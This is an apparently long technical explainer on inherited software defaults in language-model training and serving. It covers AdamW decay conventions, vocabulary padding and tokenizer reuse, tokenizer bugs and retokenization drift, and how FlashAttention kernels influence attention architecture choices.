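- paper: new weight = weight − *s* × (base learning rate × *u* + decay × weight)
- PyTorch: new weight = weight − *s* × base learning rate × (*u* + decay × weight)

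With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, PyTorch shrinks each weight by 0.0003 × 0.1 = 0.00003 of its value per step when *s* is 1. To get the same shrinkage from the paper's rule, an engineer would set the decay to 0.00003. The two rules then give identical results until someone changes the base learning rate. The table shows how a weight that receives no gradient changes, with *s* held at 1.

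| Rule and decay | Base learning rate | Shrinkage per step | Left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 74% |
| PyTorch, 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.00006 | 55% |
| Paper, 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 74% |
| Paper, 0.00003 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 | 74% |

PyTorch's optimizer receives only the current learning rate, which already includes the schedule's multiplier. To follow the paper, the optimizer would have to store the base rate and divide the current rate by it. *How to jointly tune learning rate and weight decay for AdamW* (Schaipp, 2024) gives an alternative version that does this.

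Optax uses PyTorch's rule, and its documentation notes that this differs from the paper. The difference is easy to miss in other sources. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and Chou's *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) both print PyTorch's formula and credit it to Loshchilov and Hutter. Chou also remarks that researchers long tied decay to the learning rate "without questioning". In a PyTorch forum thread, *The implementation of AdamW in torch is different from the original paper?*, one user replied that the issue was well known and asked for a fix to the "bug".

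Switching PyTorch to the paper's rule now would break existing settings. Under that rule, a decay of 0.1 removes a tenth of every weight at each step at the full learning rate, leaving about 1% after 44 such steps. MosaicML's Composer uses the paper's rule, and its developers cut the default decay from 0.01 to 0.00001 to compensate. Optimi, a smaller library, offers the same rule as *fully decoupled weight decay* but leaves it off by default for compatibility with PyTorch code.

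This arithmetic also helps outsiders interpret technical reports. OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V4 both use a weight decay of 0.1, so their code almost certainly multiplies it by the learning rate, whatever other defaults they changed. DeepSeek also uses a decay of 0.1 with Muon, so it almost certainly kept the same rule for weights that AdamW no longer updates.

### How much the rule matters

The clearest drawback of PyTorch's rule is that it makes tuning harder. Loshchilov and Hutter wanted engineers to choose the learning rate and decay almost independently. Schaipp tested both rules on a small regression problem with 1,000 weights, trying a grid of values and averaging over five random seeds. The best decay hardly depended on the learning rate under the paper's rule, but under PyTorch's, someone who doubled the learning rate had to halve the decay. Wortsman and colleagues found a similar pattern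 in language models, whose loss depended less on the learning rate under the paper's rule.

This matters most to labs that tune a small model and reuse the result on a large one. A popular method, μP, divides Adam's learning rate by 8 when a model becomes 8 times as wide. Under PyTorch's rule, the shrinkage also falls to an eighth, from 0.00003 to 0.00000375 in the example, unless an engineer raises the weight decay to 0.8. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on LLaMA-style models trained on 20 billion tokens, including one with a billion parameters. Learning rates carried over well when the shrinkage stayed constant and poorly when it fell with the learning rate.

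In their explanation, updates make the weights larger and decay makes them smaller until the two effects balance. At that equilibrium, the ratio of update size to weight size is proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate and PyTorch's decay coefficient, so doubling the learning rate raises this ratio by 41%. Under the paper's rule, doubling the learning rate eventually doubles both the updates and the weights, so the ratio stays the same. Kosson and colleagues mention that Grok-2's configuration files suggest the use of μP and that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, but this doesn't show how either lab handled decay.

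Two recent studies found little effect from weight decay. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), turning weight decay off changed the loss by at most 0.4% at the usual best learning rate, though the difference reached 11% in one model at three times that rate. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports no significant benefit from decay in training on a billion tokens. Both experiments ran for only 2,000 steps, while OLMo 2's smallest model trained for 1.9 million. At 0.00003 a step, decay removes just 6% of a weight over 2,000 steps.

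Neither the paper's rule nor PyTorch's is clearly correct. Chou argues that shrinkage should be proportional to the square of the learning rate, which neither rule provides, because the weights then keep a stable size as the schedule lowers the learning rate. A lab that tunes the learning rate and decay together can reach the same settings under either rule, so the inherited one probably just makes large labs do some extra runs, and does more harm to teams that vary only the learning rate. It can also distort research. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that a poorly tuned AdamW baseline makes a new optimizer look better than it is. Searching over learning rates at a fixed decay can produce such a baseline.

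### Padded vocabularies

Many models, like NVIDIA's Audex, have more rows in their vocabulary table than their tokenizer has tokens. Shoeybi and colleagues enlarged GPT-2's vocabulary from 50,257 entries to 51,200 to suit their hardware. Up to eight GPUs shared the table, and each multiplied matrices efficiently when it held a multiple of 128 rows. Megatron-LM still defaults to a multiple of 128, according to Fixstars' *List of Megatron-LM Acceleration Options*. The function in NVIDIA's *bridge.utils.vocab_utils* uses both the multiple and the number of GPUs to calculate the table size, so models with the same tokenizer can have tables of different sizes.

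| GPUs sharing the table | Multiple | Rows | Unused rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 50,304 | 47 |
| 2 | 256 | 50,432 | 175 |
| 4 | 512 | 50,688 | 431 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 51,200 | 943 |

The figure of 50,304 turns up in research models too, such as those in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026).

Hardware is the reason for rounding. *Balancing Pipeline Parallelism with Vocabulary Parallelism* (2024) describes a model with 256,008 vocabulary entries on 24 devices, or 10,667 per device. Adding one row per device made that number even and sped up training by about 8%. But the software sets the exact multiple, and vLLM pads to multiples of 64 by default when it serves a model. Developers can also use the spare rows. In *Why is config.vocab_size != tokenizer.vocab_size?*, Qubitium asked why Databricks' DBRX had 100,352 rows for 100,277 tokens. The answer was that padding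 speeds up multiplication and leaves room for special tokens users may want to add.

Padding has little effect on what a model writes. No training text contains the unused entries, so training pushes their probabilities towards zero.

### Causal masks of unequal length

A causal mask stops a token from attending to later ones. During ordinary training, the tokens that attend (queries) and the tokens they attend to (keys) are the same, so the mask is a square that allows attention only in its lower triangle. In serving, a model may have three tokens in its cache and receive two new ones, which gives two queries and five keys. The mask is then a two-by-five rectangle, and the software needs a rule for which corner the triangle lines up with.

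FlashAttention aligns the causal mask with the bottom right corner of the attention matrix. If the queries are the last two of five tokens, the fourth token can correctly attend to tokens 1 to 4 and the fifth to all five. Before version 2.1, released in 2023, the library aligned the mask with the top left corner, so the fourth token could attend only to token 1 and the fifth only to tokens 1 and 2. Neither could attend to itself. Code that relied on the old alignment could give different results after a library update, even if the code itself hadn't changed.

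PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.attention.bias* includes both alignments and notes that they are identical when there are as many queries as keys. The change in FlashAttention therefore had no effect on standard training with complete passages. It mattered to engineers who processed prompts in pieces, or whose models let one sequence attend to another of a different length. The default affected only how the software ran a model, although fast attention kernels can influence a model's design in other ways.

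### Sampling settings

When a serving engine picks the next token, a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely candidates. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales the results to 94% and 6%.

vLLM's own default is a temperature of 1, with no limit on how unlikely a token may be. When an engineer starts its server without specifying anything, however, vLLM looks for a file called generation_config.json, which developers can publish alongside a model's weights, and uses the settings there. Earlier versions used vLLM's neutral values unless the engineer asked for the file, and an option restores that behaviour. An update could therefore change a model's answers while its weights stayed the same. Because the new default comes from the model's developer,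 two models on the same server can also have different temperatures that nobody at the company running it chose.

### Testing whether a choice was inherited

A setting is probably an inherited default if it would have been different with another library or version and the lab gives no reason for it.

The company Writer trained Palmyra x6 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2. In *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) deliberately copy one setting from the original training, applying Muon to each attention head separately so that fine-tuning would treat those weights the same way. They also mention a second beta of 0.98 in their development software, but they give no reason for the number and cannot confirm that the final run used it.

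| Choice | Does it follow the software? | Stated reason | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay multiplied by learning rate | yes, PyTorch and Optax do it and Composer does not | compatibility, from library developers | inherited by many labs |
| Second beta of 0.95 | no, PyTorch and Optax have 0.999 | fewer jumps in the loss | convention among labs |
| Rounding up the vocabulary | only the exact multiple does | faster multiplication | hardware |
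| Mask alignment | yes, it changed between versions | correct positions for cached text | inherited |
| Muon by attention head in Palmyra x6 | no | consistency with earlier training | copied from a report |
| Second beta of 0.98 in Writer's development software | unknown | none | unknown |

Public reports rarely contain enough to answer both questions. Seven entries in the list by Dereich and colleagues are marked only "Not disclosed", and four name a form of Muon without settings. The rest give betas or learning rates but not epsilon or decay. Few labs besides Amazon's Rufus-Air team name their library versions. Configuration files are better evidence than prose. OLMo 2's file has separate switches for weight decay, off for the embeddings and on for the normalization weights and biases, so someone at least had to consider which weights should shrink. A missing explanation is weaker evidence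 of whether a value was chosen deliberately, because engineers may have tested the value and left the test out of the report. *DeepSeek-V4* lists its AdamW settings without explaining them, but an epsilon of 10⁻²⁰ is unlikely to be an oversight.

### What small teams gain from defaults

Most teams can't test every setting, and a good default saves them from expensive mistakes. Trying eight learning rates with eight weight decay values takes 64 training runs. A team that can afford only one run is better off using the defaults from a library with thousands of users than guessing. Many engineers got AdamW through PyTorch, which let them avoid the problem with L2 regularization without having read Loshchilov and Hutter.

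The benefit depends on whether the default suits the job. PyTorch's betas come from Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm, which they tested on small image classifiers. A small team that trains a language model with PyTorch's defaults gets a second beta that most large labs have dropped and a tenth of the weight decay used in OLMo 2 or DeepSeek-V4. MosaicML's developers updated the betas to match current practice and adjusted the decay when they changed the rule for applying it. Optax's maintainers kept the common rule and added two sentences of documentation, which are enough to warn an engineer who is about to copy a decay value from the original paper.

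## Tokenizer libraries and reused vocabularies

Replacing a trained model's tokenizer is hard because the model has learned what each token number stands for. Labs therefore keep tokenizers for years, and several started with one that a competitor had published. A tokenizer has four parts, and two labs can share any of them without sharing the rest.

| Part | What it determines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
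| Library | which code turns text into numbers and back | tiktoken, SentencePiece, Hugging Face Tokenizers |
| Algorithm | how to build a vocabulary and apply it to new text | byte-pair encoding, Unigram |
| Splitting rule | where to cut the text before the algorithm starts | GPT-2's rule, Llama 3's rule |
| Vocabulary | which pieces of text have a number, and which number | OpenAI's cl100k (GPT-4) and o200k (GPT-4o) |

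Google's SentencePiece library offers both byte-pair encoding and Unigram. Unigram starts with too many candidate pieces and removes the least useful, whereas byte-pair encoding starts with small pieces and merges them. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Unigram tokenizer that a Japanese project trained from scratch with SentencePiece, so the project uses Google's library but has its own vocabulary.

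### Byte-pair encoding, merge by merge

*Large Language Models* (2026) explains byte-pair encoding with an alphabet of three letters, where the first merge joins a and b and the second adds c. The string abcbabcab gives the same two merges:

1. The string starts as nine tokens: a b c b a b c a b. The pair a, b occurs three times, more than any other, so the algorithm adds ab to the vocabulary. The string becomes ab c b ab c ab.
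2. The pair ab, c now occurs twice and every other pair once. The algorithm adds abc, and the string becomes abc b abc ab.

Nine tokens have become four, and the vocabulary has grown from three entries to five. In practice, the algorithm continues until the vocabulary reaches a size the engineers chose. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. Most current tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so they can encode any text.

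### How the splitting rule changes the tokens

Before merging, most tokenizers cut the text into chunks with a regular expression, a pattern that describes strings of characters. Merges cannot cross chunk boundaries. Suppose a vocabulary contains the ten digits and four merges, learned in this order: 4 + 5, 1 + 2, 3 + 45 and 12 + 3. The number 12345 then has three different encodings under three chunking rules.

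| Rule for digits | Chunks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole number together, as in GPT-2 | 12345 | 12, 345 |
| Groups of up to three, as in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 123, 45 | 123, 45 |
| One digit at a time, as in Qwen3.8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran public text through the tokenizers of both 2026 models in the table. Single digits made up 14.9% of Qwen3.8's tokens in mathematical text.

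GPT-2's rule also treats a word as an unbroken run of Unicode letters. The scripts used for Nepali and many other Asian languages write most vowels as marks attached to a consonant, and Unicode does not class these marks as letters. The Nepali word *nepālī* has three consonants and three vowel marks, so the rule splits it into six chunks. The tokenizer cannot merge these chunks, however much text it is trained on.

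In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) trained two tokenizers that differed only in whether marks counted as part of a word. The letters-only version needed 4.78 tokens per Nepali word, while the version that included marks needed 1.58. Raising the share of Nepali text from 5% to 95% changed the letters-only result by only 1.7%, so a shortage of Nepali text, their first guess, explained little of the gap. They found letters-only rules in 63.3% of 1,345 popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The rule is often an inherited default. A common setting in Hugging Face's library applies GPT-2's rule unless a field in the tokenizer file turns it off, and GPT-2's own file omits that field.

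### Who reuses whose vocabulary

Meta used the same 32,000-token vocabulary for the first two generations of Llama. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a new 128,000-token vocabulary, which combines 100,000 tokens "from the tiktoken tokenizer" with 28,000 more for languages other than English. Tiktoken is a library that comes with several vocabularies, and Meta took the one called cl100k, which GPT-3.5 also used. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) compared the two models' merge lists and found that Llama 3's consists of GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges followed by 27,744 new ones. In Meta's sample of English, the new vocabulary raised the average token length from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, so the same text takes about a fifth fewer tokens.

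*Qwen Technical Report* (2023) says that Alibaba started from OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary and expanded it to about 152,000 entries. The Chinese company 360 also extended cl100k, to 158,000 entries, according to *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024). Both companies split numbers into single digits, as Llama had done, instead of using OpenAI's rule for numbers.

Some labs reuse an entire vocabulary. Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, compared 33 released tokenizers and found 24 distinct ones. The other nine produced the same token IDs as one of those 24 on 1,012 sentences in each of five languages. Microsoft's Phi-4, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and IBM's Granite 4.1 all match OpenAI's cl100k. OpenAI's own gpt-oss matches o200k, which *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) also found, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 matches Llama 3.

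Overlap between two vocabularies is much weaker evidence of copying, since tokenizers trained on similar web text learn many of the same tokens. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that Llama 2 shares 13,324 of its 32,000 tokens with GPT-4o, but only 9,651 with Llama 3, Meta's successor to Llama 2.

Open-weight models of 2026 range from complete reuse to new vocabularies:

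| Model | Entries | Origin of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 100,277 | OpenAI's cl100k |
| DeepSeek-V4 | about 128,000 | DeepSeek-V3, with a few special tokens added |
| Gemma 4 | 262,145 | Gemma 3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 248,077 | Qwen3.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 154,856 | no exact match in Chaudhary's comparison |
| Kimi K3 | about 160,000 | undocumented; the code uses tiktoken |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 200,061 | undocumented |
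| LLM-jp-4 | 196,608 | trained from scratch |

A vocabulary can be derived from another without matching it exactly. The vocabulary of Zhipu's earlier GLM-4.5 has 51,000 more entries than cl100k, but Chaudhary found that both need 4.76 times as many tokens for Nepali as for the same text in English. Zhipu may have extended cl100k without adding much Nepali, though these figures aren't enough to establish that.

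Repairing an inherited rule works best before training. Alibaba replaced both the rule and the vocabulary between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and Nepali went from needing 4.42 times as many tokens as English to 2.20 times. Chaudhary tried to repair finished models instead, giving Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B a corrected rule and 32,000 new Nepali merges. Nepali then took about as many tokens as English, but after further training on a gigabyte of each language, the versions with their original tokenizers still predicted Nepali text best. Chaudhary's training run was short, and a longer one might have closed the gap. Regmi and colleagues trained small models from scratch, and the corrected rule improved their results on the same kind of measure by 4.4%.

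### Errors in shared tokenizer code

A program can have the right vocabulary and still encode text wrongly if it splits the text by the wrong rule. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, applied a splitting rule inherited from GPT-2 to all models with byte-pair encoding. As a result, it tokenized some text differently from the way Llama 3's training data had been tokenized. A llama.cpp fix later that month, *llama : fix BPE pre-tokenization*, added separate rules for Llama 3 and DeepSeek models, tests for numbers, and a field in model files that names the right rule.

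Files that people had already converted lacked this field. *llama.cpp choosing BPE pre-tokenizer logic*, by ink-splatters, reproduces code from the repaired program that prints a warning when the field is missing and falls back on the default rule. Users had to convert the models again or download new copies, such as a Llama 3 70B labelled "BPE-fix" on Hugging Face.

In 2025 a similar error affected Mistral models. The tokenizer file that Hugging Face's Transformers library loaded for Mistral Small 3.1 contained the wrong rule, while Mistral's own library had the right one. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* gives the word *The* in single quotation marks as an example. The correct tokens are the opening mark, *The* and the closing mark. The wrong rule had a case-insensitive branch for English contractions such as the *'t* in *don't*, so it matched the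 opening mark and the *T* and left *he* as a separate chunk.

The wrong rule was identical to Llama 3's, which llama.cpp's *tokenizer : BPE fixes* quotes in full. Someone had probably reused Llama 3's rule when converting the file. It also grouped digits in threes, whereas Mistral's rule separates them. That should have done little harm, because a vocabulary learned from separate digits has no merges that join them. Mistral found that less than 1% of tokens differed, but warned that anyone who had fine-tuned with the faulty file might have needed longer training or got a worse result.

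Hugging Face released its Mistral patch in Transformers 4.57.2 on 24 November 2025. It published version 4.57.3 the next day to fix a typo in the patch and a bug in loading models from local files, then withdrew 4.57.2. The new code also warned people about Mistral's rule when they loaded other models, and one Llama 3 user complained of seeing the warning thousands of times. NewReleases' *Release v5.6.0* records that Hugging Face fixed another error in the patch in April 2026, along with an unrelated fault in the Kimi K2.5 tokenizer.

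A lab can also introduce errors by reusing its own files. Kimi K3's vocabulary has 163,840 entries, numbered 0 to 163,839. According to a bug report on Hugging Face, the model's tokenizer file gave seven special tokens the numbers 163,840 to 163,846, which are outside that range. Moonshot had apparently copied the list from Kimi K2, although K3 has its own equivalents inside the vocabulary.

### Decoding and encoding can change the tokens

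Decoding joins the text of successive tokens, so different token sequences can produce the same text. With the five-entry vocabulary from the earlier example, a model could write abc as one token, as ab and c, or as a, b and c. Encoding always splits the same text the same way, so re-encoding any of the three gives the single token abc. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives an example in which a model writes HAVING as H and AVING, and the tokenizer later encodes it as HAV and ING.

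A faulty splitting rule makes it more common for tokens to change when they are decoded and encoded again. Hugging Face's *use_fast=False tokenizer broken* describes a Mistral-Nemo loader whose outdated rule turned four tokens into eleven in this way. The loader with the current rule returned the original four.

A reader of the text would not notice this, but it can disrupt reinforcement learning, because the training library needs the exact tokens that the serving engine generated. Many tools for building agents use an interface that traditionally returned only text, so the training code had to convert the answers back into tokens. If it rewards HAV and ING, it adjusts the probabilities of two tokens that the model never generated. Training code can often correct for a mismatch between training and serving by comparing each token's old and new probabilities, but that doesn't work here because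 the two lists contain different tokens.

Calls to outside tools cause further changes. A model writes such a call in JSON, a text format for structured data, and the software parses it into an object and later converts it back to text. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) shows how this can add spaces after commas and colons. The vLLM project warns that some parsers also repair invalid JSON, so the model's mistakes don't show up in training.

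The remedy is to keep the original token numbers. vLLM has been able to return them with the text since version 0.10.2. Miles, a reinforcement learning library that LMSYS describes, keeps one growing list of them for each task and encodes only new messages from outside the model. It still needs adjustments for particular models. For instance, Qwen3 stops at the marker that ends its turn, but its standard conversation format has a line break after that marker, so Miles adds the missing line break token.

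### What a shared vocabulary implies

Phi-4, OLMo 2 and Granite 4.1 all reuse OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary, which needs 4.76 times as many tokens for Nepali as for English, so users can fit less Nepali into a prompt of a given length. Sharing a vocabulary also lets engineers train one model to imitate another by comparing their probabilities entry by entry, and reuse software built around the same token numbers. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) accepts these benefits but argues that developers rarely test or document whether a reused tokenizer suits its new purpose.

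A model learns about each token from its training data, which can change while the vocabulary stays the same. DeepSeek kept V3's vocabulary for V4 but assembled a new training corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, with more long documents and a larger multilingual part, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The text used to build a vocabulary can also differ greatly from the text used to train the model. Each merge joins the pair of tokens that is most frequent at that point, so the order of the merges gives clues about the tokenizer's training text. *Data Mixture Inference* used this order to estimate that the text behind Llama 3's added merges was 48.5% non-English, while Meta said high-quality non-English text made up just over 5% of the model's training data.

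Models with different vocabularies can also have the same untrained tokens. Zhang and colleagues examined the weights of four models from three developers, which used three different vocabularies, and found that the same 13 single-byte tokens had received no training in all four. These byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding, but every tokenizer that starts from all 256 bytes includes them.

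## How fast attention code influences model architecture

Labs often redesign attention because its cost grows with the square of the length of the text, and a new design usually needs new kernels. Some researchers argue that this gives established designs an unfair advantage:

1. Engineers can test a design at scale only if it runs fast.
2. It runs fast only if someone has written an efficient kernel for it.
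3. Efficient kernels exist mainly for popular designs.
4. Popular designs therefore stay ahead for reasons other than merit.

Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes how research ideas can succeed because they suit the hardware and software available, whether or not they are better than their rivals. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this idea to generative AI and suggests that chips built for transformers may be holding back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it token by token. PyTorch's *FlexAttention*, a post introducing a tool for writing new kinds of attention, calls the reliance on existing kernels a "software lottery". Researchers could once try an idea by combining a few PyTorch operations. They now compare everything with highly optimised kernels, and an idea without its own kernel is likely to run slowly or exhaust the GPU's memory.

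One reply is that researchers don't have to accept existing tools. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before they are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build those chips. The same approach should be easier with software, since a good kernel takes months to develop rather than the years needed for a new chip.

### How FlashAttention works

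In attention, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The model scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, entry by entry, adding up the results and scaling the sum by a constant. A function called softmax then turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output for each query is the weighted average of the values.

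Simple attention code computes the whole table of scores between tokens, writes it to the GPU's main memory and reads it back for the softmax. For 8,192 tokens, one head has 8,192 × 8,192 scores, about 67 million. In 16-bit numbers they take 134 MB, and a layer with 32 heads needs over 4 GB. FlashAttention never stores the whole table. It loads a block of queries into the small, fast memory on the chip and goes through the keys and values one block at a time. With blocks of 128 tokens, the table for one head consists of 4,096 square tiles, and a causal mask lets the kernel skip nearly half of them.

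Softmax divides by a total for the whole row, which isn't available until the kernel has processed every tile. The kernel also has to subtract the row's highest score from every score before it computes the exponentials, because *e* to the power of 89 is already too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. The subtraction doesn't change the final weights, but the highest score isn't available in advance either. For each query, the kernel therefore keeps the highest score so far, a running sum of exponentials and a running output. When a tile contains a new highest score, the kernel scales down the old sum and output to match.

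Suppose a query has scores of 1, 1, 3 and 2 for four tokens with values of 4, 8, 3 and 2. This example uses powers of 2 instead of *e* and puts two tokens in each tile to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Step | Highest score | Running sum | Running output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tile: scores 1 and 1, values 4 and 8 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Rescale by 2 to the power of (1 − 3), or ¼ | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
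| Second tile: scores 3 and 2, values 3 and 2 | 3 | 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 |

Dividing the output by the sum gives 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5, the same result as processing the whole row at once. Without the rescaling, the answer would be 16 ÷ 3.5, or about 4.57. FlashAttention therefore computes exact attention, although its rounding can differ from that of other kernels.

Training needs the attention weights again in the backward pass. Instead of storing them, the kernel saves one number per query, which combines the highest score and the sum, and uses it to recompute each tile. For 8,192 queries, these numbers take up about 33 KB per head in 32-bit form, compared with 134 MB for the table. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) count two large matrix multiplications in the forward pass and five in the backward pass, and one of the five repeats earlier work. The extra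 arithmetic takes less time than moving the table in and out of main memory would. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the original FlashAttention ran two to three times as fast as PyTorch's standard attention code.

### Which chips the current version supports

The algorithm has hardly changed since 2022, but its developers have rewritten the code for successive generations of NVIDIA chips.

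| Version | Year | Main change | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2022 | tiles and recomputation | NVIDIA GPUs of the time |
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | spreads one sequence over more of the GPU | NVIDIA A100 and later; AMD MI200 and MI300 |
| FlashAttention-3 | 2024 | overlaps computation with data movement; 8-bit numbers | NVIDIA Hopper (H100) |
| FlashAttention-4 | 2026 | rebalances the work for chips with faster matrix units | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell (B200) |

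FlashAttention-3 does not run on Blackwell because NVIDIA replaced the matrix instructions it uses. Exponentials also limit speed more on Blackwell, because a B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as an H100 but its special unit for exponentials is no faster per clock cycle. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that on a typical tile, the multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles. If the kernel did one after the other, the matrix units would be idle half the time. FlashAttention-4 works on two tiles at once, so one tile's exponentials overlap with the other's multiplications. It also computes some exponentials on other parts of the chip and skips rescaling when it isn't needed. With 16-bit numbers it reached 1,613 teraflops, 71% of the B200's theoretical maximum.

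The official download page, PyPI's *Flash Attention CUTE (CUDA Template Engine) implementation*, lists Hopper and Blackwell as the supported GPUs. The package was still in beta in late September 2026, with a new version almost every week, according to the release list in *Flash Attention 4* by Guessous, a PyTorch engineer. On AMD chips, the project's older package provides FlashAttention-2, according to CERN's *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1*. Google's TPUs need separate kernels. The best public kernel may therefore not run on a lab's chips, even if the lab uses the most standard form of attention.

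### Designs that lost for lack of software

The clearest case is ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Its inventors reported that it helped models handle longer texts than they had trained on. MosaicML used ALiBi but later switched to rotary embeddings, the more common way of representing position. *FlexAttention*, by PyTorch's developers, reports that MosaicML mainly blamed a "lack of kernel support". The idea itself was not hard to implement, since the change to the scores takes one line of code. PyTorch was promoting a remedy for this problem, but the explanation came from MosaicML.

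MiniMax, a Chinese lab, offers a larger but less clear-cut case. Its Text-01 and M1 models mixed full attention with a form of linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead of the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The cost of each new token then stays the same however long the text is. In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which used full attention throughout. Sun, who led the model's pre-training, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The software for linear attention was much less mature. Many linear designs spent so much time moving data that they left a large part of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, even in training. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but to achieve this in practice MiniMax would have had to solve three problems:

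- storing the summary in low precision without harming the results
- reusing work on text that several requests have in common
- combining linear attention with speculative decoding, in which a quick draft proposes tokens and the full model checks them

These difficulties support the argument, and a July report on a MiniMax seminar (2025), published before M2 came out, had also noted that existing training and serving systems favoured traditional transformers. But Sun thought the three problems were solvable and treated quality as the more serious obstacle. MiniMax's mixed design had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning when the lab trained a larger model. Sun complained mainly that testing for such weaknesses is slow and expensive. LMSYS (2025) similarly concluded that efficient attention needs good evaluation, data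 and infrastructure together. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), whose team builds mixed models, disputed the popular view that MiniMax had shown efficient attention to be a dead end. Poor software made linear attention more expensive to use, but M2 might well have used full attention even with perfect kernels.

### Staying compatible with existing tools

A lab can also avoid the problem by choosing a design that existing software supports. The developers of InternLM2, a 2024 model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, said they followed Llama's structure so that their model would work with the inference tools and kernels others had built around Llama.

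In *Architecture-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Makes Sliding-Window Attention Competitive in Math Reasoning*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, made a similar choice for a less standard design, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. They chose it partly because it can use the weights of an existing model and run on FlashAttention. They converted a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to this design and trained it on worked solutions to math problems. With windows of 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 tokens, its average score was 6.1, 9.0 and 17.8 points below that of a full-attention model with the same training.

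Sliding windows may have done worse at this stage because most of the worked solutions came from models with full attention, and may have relied on details too far back for a window to reach. Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, so each model learned from its own answers. After the same number of steps, the model with the largest window was only 0.4 points behind full attention. In another comparison, a 4,000-token window lowered the score by 6.4 points when the training solutions came from a full-attention model, but by only 0.7 points when they came from a model with that window. These results cover only small models and mathematics, but they suggest that a popular design can benefit from training data made for it as well as from kernels, so researchers might underestimate a new design even with a perfect kernel for it.

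### Waiting for support in serving engines

Running a model with an unusual architecture requires software that supports it. Writer's Palmyra x6 has the same architecture as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its weights. GLM-5.2 selects tokens for attention as GLM-5 does but reuses the selections across several layers, a feature called IndexShare. Du and colleagues warn that serving any model based on GLM-5.2, which includes Palmyra x6, requires software with explicit support for IndexShare, such as SGLang 0.5.13.post1 or later. A company that has pinned an older SGLang release must upgrade or add the feature itself.

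Engineers often add this support one architecture at a time. Release notes from Modular, which makes another serving engine, list separate additions for Kimi K2.5, OLMo 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from well-known developers. Sun remarks that great models attract great engineers to optimise them. That is more reassuring for a lab with a strong model than for an unknown group with a promising design. For GLM-5.2, the need for this support caused a delay and some extra work but did not stop anyone from using the design.

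### Labs that write their own kernels

DeepSeek is the best-known exception to the argument. It develops its own attention designs and kernels, and publishes many of the kernels. Moonshot AI did something similar in October 2025 with Kimi Linear, which uses linear attention in three of every four layers. Moonshot released the kernels and code for running the model in vLLM, so others could use the design without writing that software themselves.

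Zhipu then chose DeepSeek's sparse attention for GLM-5 after comparing several alternatives. *GLM-5* describes tests on an older 9-billion-parameter model in which Zhipu replaced full attention in half the layers and continued training on 190 billion tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the original model scored 75.3 at 128,000 tokens. Simply alternating full attention with sliding windows reduced the score to 44.9, and a linear design called Gated DeltaNet reduced it to 64.0. Zhipu tested DeepSeek's design on a different model, where it lowered that model's score by only 0.35 points. Zhipu calls the design "lossless by construction", which is too strong because each token attends to only 2,048 earlier ones. When Zhipu added it to GLM-5, scores rose on two long-text tests and fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on another, HotpotQA.

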